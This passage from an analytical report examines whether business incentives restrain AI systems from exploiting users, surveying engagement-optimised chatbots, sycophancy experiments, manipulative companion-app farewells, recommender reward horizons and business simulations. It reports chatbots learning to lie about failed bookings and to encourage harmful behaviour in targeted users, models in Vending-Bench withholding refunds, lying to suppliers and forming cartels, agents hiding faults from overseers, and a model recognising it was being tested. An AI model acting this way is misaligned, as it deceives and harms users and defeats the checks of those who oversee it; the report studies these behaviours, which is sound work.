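The caveat is weaker when software writes the candidates and the company tests several at once. *SAGE* (2026) describes eight rounds of this on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each round, an automated system used recent conversations to write new instructions for the chatbot. The developers tested the candidates for about 48 hours and kept the one with the best next-day retention. Seven rounds produced a winner. Multiplying the measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in next-day retention, but this is too high because the candidate with the best result also tends to be the luckiest. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, which is still a large gain from mainly rewriting instructions.

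More retention may be good for people who use a therapy app. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), also about Ash, argues that nobody benefits from treatment without returning to it. It cites evidence that heavier use of Ash was associated with larger improvements on a depression questionnaire. But people who are getting better may also be more willing to continue. Next-day return is also an awkward target for a service that should help some people enough that they no longer need it.

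Meta has been unusually open about pursuing engagement in its social chatbots, which let people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, which Meta built between January 2024 and September 2025 with the stated goal of improving the breadth and depth of engagement. Trained annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and Meta trained a reward model to predict their rankings. Other models predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and Meta used these predictions to choose training examples.

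Meta compared each new version with the old one for seven days. Seven of the eight versions it tested on the public increased engagement, the best by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Part of this gain may come from a better product, since the rate at which characters followed their instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. A week is too short to tell whether people will still have these conversations, or still value them, in a year.

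### Training on approval from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when users' ratings dominate a chatbot's training. The researchers started with small, safety-trained models and retrained them over several rounds, using other language models to play the users and rate each response.

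In one task, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and simulated users disliked hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should take the trip. In another task, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage it. These responses appeared within a few rounds of training.

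Williams and colleagues then made the second task more realistic by having only 2% of users reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

A company would have trouble noticing this and would have little financial reason to look for it. Suppose that half of the targeted 2% are eventually harmed so badly that they stop using the service. The company would lose 1% of its users over many months, while its ratings would improve from the first week. The repeat-sale condition would restrain the company only if it gained very little from the extra approval, although a lawsuit by one badly harmed user could outweigh a larger gain.

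Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it then learned to talk people out of the trip, which is harder to detect. A company that checks for manipulation may therefore end up with a chatbot that manipulates people more subtly.

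The results depend on simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of these users' behaviour was unrealistic. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers rewarded results over as many as ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments show only that a short-sighted learner can exploit users.

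### Companion apps that don't want users to leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 farewell responses from each app.

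In five of the apps, 37.4% of the responses used emotional tactics to keep the user, such as guilt or a hint of something interesting to come. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such responses. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to what the companies designed their apps to do. That is plausible, but a model trained on romantic fiction might also beg a user to stay even if nobody planned it.

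The researchers next tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Companion's reply to "goodbye" | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app |
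|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral goodbye. Begging and describing physical restraint also made people much keener to stop using the app, so a company that cared about retention would have reason to drop them. Hinting at one more thing was the most effective at keeping people and had no detectable effect on their wish to stop using the app. A company that measured only engagement might use all five tactics, but one that also measured retention would probably keep the hint, which people are least likely to resent.

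Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, and anger explained part of the increase in messages across all the tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. A company that counts messages would record these attempts to leave as engagement.

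The last column shows what people expected to do after reading a single exchange. A hint that works once may irritate users by the twentieth goodbye, and the experiment can't show this. De Freitas and colleagues mention that companion apps have very long sessions but lose many users in the long run. Manipulative farewells may contribute to those losses, though people could also leave because the novelty has worn off.

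### Whether flattery costs retention or earns it

If the argument for restraint is right, people will eventually tire of a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. Experiments so far have mostly measured whether people like the flattery when they first encounter it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots flatter users. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

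In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half talked to a version that approved of their behaviour, and half to one that disapproved. Compared with the people who met disapproval, those who met approval rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

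Cheng and colleagues conclude that flattery drives engagement, but they recorded what people said they would do, not whether they came back. The 13% is the difference between a chatbot that takes the user's side and one that criticises them, so some of it may come from people disliking criticism. The study did not test a version that does neither by default, as an honest adviser would.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment that partly answers this objection. In it, 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then said which one they would most want to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the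 most useful advice. Almost half of the participants preferred one of the other two, so a company could build a business on candour, but a company with a single default personality would get more users by flattering them.

The paper's main finding concerns the later effects of using a flattering chatbot. If the chatbot makes other people seem like harder work, this would, in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, lower the value of what the user could do elsewhere. The user would then stay longer, and measured retention would improve.

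Sycophancy makes some users trust a chatbot less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT and finds that about 9.5% of them express serious concern about sycophancy. Users who wanted accurate analysis complained that the chatbot accepted their corrections even when the corrections were wrong. Others welcomed its support and compared it to a technique that therapists use. People who write about chatbots online are not typical users, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many would leave.

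The question matters more when chatbots have memory, because a company could add memory for good reasons and also get more flattery and lock-in. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. The researchers then compared how five models behaved with and without this history. Four became more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. A chatbot that remembers someone's job, illnesses and family is also more useful to them and harder to replace.

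Developers may also make chatbots flatter users deliberately, to avoid losing them. Goedecke quotes the technology executive Mikhail Parakhin on an early version of chatbot memory that let people read their own profiles. Users objected to being described as having, for example, "narcissistic tendencies". According to Parakhin, the developers then hid the profiles and trained the model to be extremely sycophantic. This account comes from a single social media post, but it describes developers who foresaw that candour would annoy people and changed the product because of it.

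Paying customers have shown some attachment to a chatbot's warm manner. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that the new model felt colder, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for subscribers. The protesters were not asking for the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and some preferred GPT-4o for other reasons. Still, the protest makes it hard to believe that users reliably punish a company when its chatbot is too nice.

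A company could settle much of this by giving a random group of users a more candid chatbot for a year and counting how many stayed. No such result is public. On current evidence, crude flattery damages trust quickly, but milder flattery probably helps retention, at least for a while, among people who come for advice or companionship.

### Stated aims and actual targets

In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. It said it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. A company could follow this policy fully and still build a flattering chatbot, because flattery seems to make people more willing to return.

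The New York Times reported in November 2025 that an internal OpenAI memo had set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, at a time of strong competition. This doesn't contradict the August statement. A team could reach the goal by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate, and OpenAI had by then promised that testers' unease could stop a launch. But in April OpenAI had put favourable numbers ahead of its testers' unease, and a growth target with a deadline gives teams another reason to trust such numbers. Outsiders can't check how often the new rule has stopped a launch.

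OpenAI's rules for advertising are similar. The company promises not to optimise for time spent and says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Keeping to the second rule would prevent an obvious kind of exploitation, in which the chatbot recommends whatever an advertiser pays for. Neither rule limits how often people visit. Each visit gives OpenAI another chance to show an ad, so advertising makes a daily user more valuable even if the company ignores time spent.

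Anthropic's stated position is stricter, because it rejects ads altogether and is also wary of pursuing return visits. That is easier to promise for a company with no ad revenue to lose. Anthropic also hasn't published its launch criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses A/B tests to select changes that increase return visits anyway.

Companies that sell companionship make fewer promises of this sort. In July 2025 xAI launched Ani, an animated companion with an affection score that users can raise through conversation. Nie and colleagues say that Meta's goal for its characters was engagement, and the company's published results fit that goal. Character.AI gave up a lot of engagement in November 2025, when it barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. But parents had already sued the company over harm to their children, so the decision is better evidence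 that legal threats influenced the company than that it was thinking ahead about retention.

### Subscribers and business customers

A company that sells subscriptions doesn't need users to spend extra minutes in its app, but it still has a reason to make them attached. Replika and Character.ai carried no ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, yet they answered 31% and 26.5% of goodbyes with manipulation. The three apps with ads averaged 43%, although one of them, Chai, had the lowest rate of the five. Five apps are too few to establish a pattern, but Replika and Character.ai show that a company can manipulate its users without selling advertising. A sixth app, Flourish, used no manipulative farewells and had neither ads nor paid extras.

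A subscriber who feels that a companion chatbot depends on her will keep paying to avoid hurting it. The company would earn most if she were too attached to cancel but sent few messages, so it has a reason to discourage the most compulsive use but not attachment.

Business customers change the incentive more, at least where somebody checks the work. If a coding assistant praises a faulty program, the program still fails, and the employer who pays for the assistant has no reason to value the praise. A chatbot company whose product flatters then loses business quickly, and the repeat-sale condition works best when the loss is quick. The check is weaker when a manager asks for an opinion on her own strategy. She may enjoy the agreement, recommend the product to colleagues and not discover for two years that the strategy was bad.

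Companies that sell to both businesses and consumers could train one candid model for everyone, extending the standards of business work to consumers, or they could treat the two groups differently. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would let people choose among several default personalities. This respects their different preferences, but it would also let a company give accurate, critical answers to customers who would leave without them and flatter those who would leave if it stopped.

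## Whether greater capability brings a longer horizon

Capability alone is not enough for the restraint argument, because how well an optimiser reaches its goal is separate from its horizon. In the report's opening example, exploiting users earns more in total for the first ten months and less after that. An optimiser that has to maximise ten months' earnings will exploit users if it forecasts perfectly, while a poor forecaster with the same goal might overestimate the damage and treat them well by mistake.

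An optimiser of this week's clicks has no reason to consider next year, even if it optimises perfectly. Greater capability would help it find headlines that attract more clicks, but users' trust would matter to it only if they could withdraw that trust within the week.

Few people would give a capable AI agent such a narrow goal, though. They might instead tell it to "make this company succeed". People wouldn't call a company successful if it made a record profit in December and had no customers by March. The agent can therefore infer a time horizon from what people ordinarily mean by success, even if the owners don't specify one, and a more capable agent should infer it better.

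This is plausible for agents that follow the spirit of an instruction. But training also has to make an agent act on what it understands. When OpenAI's update made GPT-4o flatter people, the model could probably still have explained why flattery makes for bad advice. What an agent should infer also depends on what the owners want. If they plan to sell the company in six months, an agent that understands this and acts on it will make the company look good until the sale.

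### Training a recommender on later rewards

Recommenders usually have no broad instruction to interpret, because engineers write the horizon into the reward. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how this works at Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures called Pins. Ideally, the recommender would maximise the expected value of

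R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Each recommendation has its own R, which is 1 if the user comes back within a set time afterwards and 0 if not. The discount factor is γ.

Return visits are a poor training signal, however. They are rarer than clicks, the system has to wait for them, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them. Suppose a user sees 300 Pins on Monday and returns on Thursday. She may have come back because of one recipe, a notification, or a wedding she is planning. If the system credits all 300 Pins, it mostly rewards Pins that made no difference, and it needs an enormous amount of data to identify the ones that did, by which time people's interests may have changed.

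Earlier researchers often used reinforcement learning for this problem. According to Wang and colleagues, these systems needed a lot of data and carefully designed rewards, which might not carry over from one part of a service to another. Some researchers had already replaced return visits with earlier signals. One group rewarded users' time spent on an item and their returns to it, and Netflix designed its own proxy for long-term satisfaction.

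Pinterest calls its substitutes downstream rewards. To find them, its researchers studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became active, meaning they used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict from a single day's behaviour who would become active. Given one person who did and one who didn't, it picked the right one 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

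Saving Pins and exploring chains of related ones were associated with later activity. People who clicked more than usual were less likely to become active, once the researchers controlled for how many Pins people had seen and how often they usually clicked. Without those controls, the association between clicks and later activity had looked positive. These are only correlations, so Pinterest still had to test the rewards on live users.

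For each recommendation, one of the new rewards adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow in the same session. With a discount factor of 0.9, a save at the next step counts as 1 and a save at the fifth step as 0.66. With a factor of 0.5, the later save counts as 0.06. The sum stops when the session ends, so a save next week adds nothing, however high the discount factor is.

Pinterest tested the rewards on its home page for three to four weeks. Rewarding deeper sessions raised weekly active users by 0.1%, and a similar change to notifications raised them by about 0.11%. The company generally chose the weights in its ranking formula to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. So it didn't have to give up quick gains, and these results don't show whether it would accept fewer clicks in return for more retention.

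Another reward penalised Pins that people opened and closed within a second. The first version improved the home page's overall figures, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention falling among less active users. The one-second limit suited frequent users, but less active users often found something useful in a Pin after half a second. Pinterest shortened the limit for less active users, and in a month-long test the trends were positive for both groups. Pinterest found the mistake because people kept measuring the results, and a better ranking model with the same one-second rule would not have revealed it.

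### How long "long-term" is

The systems that companies describe as long-term look ahead by hours, days or weeks:

| System | What the reward covers | How the company checks it |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's ranking model | Behaviour within a session | Business metrics that arrive days or weeks later |
| Pinterest's recommenders | Activity within a session or day | Tests of about a month |
| Kuaishou's advertising system | Predicted results over seven days | Measured results over seven days |

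If a firm earns a steady profit and discounts at 10% a year, the next four weeks make up less than 1% of its value. A system can therefore perform well over any of these horizons while taking little account of the firm's future.

*DMRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. A language model edits a document of instructions, which an agent follows to adjust ad settings. Live tests measure first-day effects, and a predictor uses these effects to estimate the results over a week.

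Some effects changed sign within just seven days. One existing method raised a measure of advertisers' expected spending by 0.76% on the first day but lowered it by 0.91% over the week. Zhang and colleagues' own system reduced time in the app by 0.02% on the first day and raised it by 0.08% over the week. If the first-day drop isn't just noise, the system gave up a very small immediate gain for a larger one later.

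Zhang and colleagues also tried five sizes of the model that edits the instructions. Their combined measure of economic value fell by 0.021% with the smallest model, but rose by 0.064% with the second-largest and 0.030% with the largest. The difference between the two largest models may be due to chance, since the full system's gain ranged from 0.021% to 0.064% in tests at different times. All five models had the same seven-day target. A larger model could have hit that target more reliably, but the target did not reward longer-term value.

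Developers may also want a short horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method called MONA, in which an overseer rewards each step according to where it is likely to lead, and later outcomes don't change that reward. In their experiments, this prevented multi-step schemes that earned reward in unintended ways. A recommender trained this way would gain no reward by changing people's tastes now to get more clicks later, but it would be only as far-sighted as its overseer.

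A system that cares only about results people can check quickly may also be hard to use for distant questions. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes breaking such questions into short steps. If a firm asked in January how many users would remain in June, the system would predict its own February forecast and receive a reward in February if that prediction was right. It would repeat this each month until the real number was available in June. A firm could get a long-range forecast this way from a system with a short horizon, but someone at the firm would still have to act on it.

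### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

An optimiser scored over many years still has to predict what will happen in that time. In a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead one looks. They were mainly questioning whether AI systems could take control from humanity, but the argument also applies to running a company.

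Barak and Edelman's central point is that the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but its advantage shrinks for later dates until neither does much better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business, where the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict.

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human can understand and check the reasoning. In the second, the AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody can evaluate until it has run its course, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons too long to explain. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work outside games,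 or that a sensible board would trust them.

They also expect training to favour short horizons. If every step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, a system gets through 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Developers will therefore train many powerful systems on results that arrive quickly.

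Barak and Edelman think that such systems won't develop longer-term plans of their own. Their example is a program that writes software and the tests for its future work. It could accept a low score now for writing a faulty test, then pass that test easily later. They say it won't, because training rewards each task separately. That is right for ordinary training, but the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues often selected learners that did make such sacrifices.

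Barak and Edelman's evidence from human leaders is weaker. Swedish men who ran firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average on the army's cognitive tests, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If this kind of intelligence were the key to long-range decisions, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1%. But running a company also takes experience and other abilities, and firms don't always choose the best candidate. When a commenter raised these objections, Edelman agreed that this argument might be the weakest point in the essay.

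If Barak and Edelman are right about prediction, a company that installs a better optimiser will become much better at raising clicks but only slightly better at foreseeing a loss of trust five years away. It might then exploit its users more. But a company often doesn't need a five-year forecast to see a reason for restraint. Within months, Google could detect that people were learning to ignore ads, and Pandora's listeners took little more than a year to show their full response. A company could also follow a simple rule such as "don't cheat your customers", and Barak and Edelman expect such rules to do as well as sophisticated analysis over long periods.

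One commenter accepted much of the essay but argued that AI systems would acquire longer horizons as companies corrected the systems' mistakes. Suppose a company rewards a programming agent for how well its software seems to work in the first hour. The agent may learn to hide faults for that long. When the company finds the faults weeks later, it can train the agent to avoid them. The agent may then learn to write better software, or it may learn to hide faults so well that nobody finds them later either, which would give it a longer horizon that nobody intended.

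The same could happen with a recommender. A company that sees clickbait driving users away after a month can extend the reward to cover that month. This removes the incentive to show clickbait, but not the incentive to cause harm that takes a year to appear or that users never notice.

One of the essay's authors replied that hidden faults would hurt the company using the agent, as a dishonest employee would, so the company would take serious steps to prevent them. He accepted that the objection would be convincing if other people suffered nearly all the harm. In the lawsuits against Meta, schools and families said that they had suffered much of it.

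Barak and Edelman's side of the discussion also described how a company might use AI safely. Its leaders would choose a distant goal, while separate AI systems wrote code, tested it and measured the results against simple targets, such as faster pages or more clicks on ads. Each system's work would be easy to check. But platforms already organise their human employees in a similar way, and giving teams simple targets is one reason platforms exploit users. The leaders would still have to choose targets that protect the company's long-term value. Barak and Edelman suggest that a great chief executive's intuition is often about which metrics matter, such as putting user experience ahead of short-term profit.

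Another commenter suggested rewarding an agent for the predicted long-term consequences of its actions. Edelman called this an interesting middle ground, though he thought it closer to an agent with long-term goals. Kuaishou's predictor already does something similar over seven days.

### Language models that run a business

In tests with simulated businesses, language models make decisions over months or years of simulated time. The first models tested this way couldn't follow a plan consistently. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) had them run a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes forgot orders, misread delivery dates or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

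*Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic instructed Claude to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. The sentence that set this task gave no time period, so Claude could have inferred a long one. Anthropic found that Claude came close to success but was prone to strange failures, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a capable agent would interpret such an instruction.

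The current version of the simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year, and scores it on its bank balance at the end. According to Epoch AI, suppliers may be dishonest, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds. A second version, the Arena, has several models run competing machines at the same location.

Profits have risen quickly. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. Reports of how some of the models behaved, in one version of the test or the other, are less encouraging:

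| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organised a price cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Denied refunds, lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Ignored complaints that called for refunds, invented rival bids from suppliers |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |
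| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented past prices, misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |

According to the unofficial site Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its year-end successes and said it had saved hundreds of dollars. The description of Opus 5 comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which relies on another news report. The last three rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which found no collusion among those models.

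Better results did not always come with worse behaviour. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without such tactics. The article's source was Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessor, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it took part in fewer price cartels and did not deceive anyone.

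The next Claude model went back towards the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models misbehave when training rewards it and then find ways to justify themselves. This explanation is hard to prove from the outside, but it fits the uneven record better than the idea that models' honesty rises or falls with capability.

### Whether cheating costs the agent anything

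A simulation can test the argument for restraint only if cheated customers buy less later. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an outline of the rules, lists the day, season, weather and price as influences on sales but doesn't mention reputation. If nothing else affects sales, refusing a refund loses no business, and an agent told to maximise its money should refuse however far ahead it plans. In that case, the models that refused refunds cheated customers when it lost them no business, which doesn't show what they would do if customers could leave.

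Suppose instead that refusing a $3 refund made a customer leave 20% of the time, and that each customer brought in $1 of profit a week. With 50 weeks left in the year, refusing would cost an expected $10, so a capable agent would pay the refund. With 10 weeks left, refusing would cost only $2, so the agent would refuse. It would treat customers fairly until about 15 weeks before the end of the year and then start cheating them, because money earned after that year doesn't count towards its score. Klein and Leffler's seller with a known closing date has the same incentive.

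Several tests from 2026 come closer to what is needed. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent earns a client's trust by completing tasks successfully. Trust reduces the work that later tasks require and gives access to better ones. Working for one client slightly reduces trust with all the others, so the agent must choose which clients to focus on. Better models built more trust, which is good evidence that capability helps an agent pursue gains that arrive later within a fixed horizon. But the agent earns trust by doing good work, so the test doesn't show whether it would turn down a profitable chance to cheat.

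*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a start-up for 500 simulated days. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast how many customers would leave and how much cash the company would have under different plans. The argument for restraint depends on this kind of foresight, but the models tested by June 2026 still struggled to combine it with everything else a business needs.

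*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) uses data from the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall to simulate a year of trading in which a shop's sales depend partly on its reputation. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did best, and improved as the year went on. If mistreating buyers lowers a shop's reputation enough, the simulation could directly test whether greater capability brings a longer horizon. Researchers would have to compare how models of different strength treat customers, since rising profit doesn't show whether customers were treated fairly.

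*CoffeeBench* (2026) examines pressure from targets. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers, and trade with each other for 90 simulated days to maximise their own income. To study misconduct, the researchers then give both roasters the same revenue target and change which model runs the rival roaster. The target puts an AI agent in a position like that of the finance executives who said they would sacrifice value to meet a quarterly target.

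An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, a November 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in Vending-Bench. It recalled from the published paper that each product had a base level of sales, a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and finished twelfth. Recognising the test did not help it run the business better, but a more skilful agent could use the same knowledge to infer that its customers' trust has no value after the simulated year ends.
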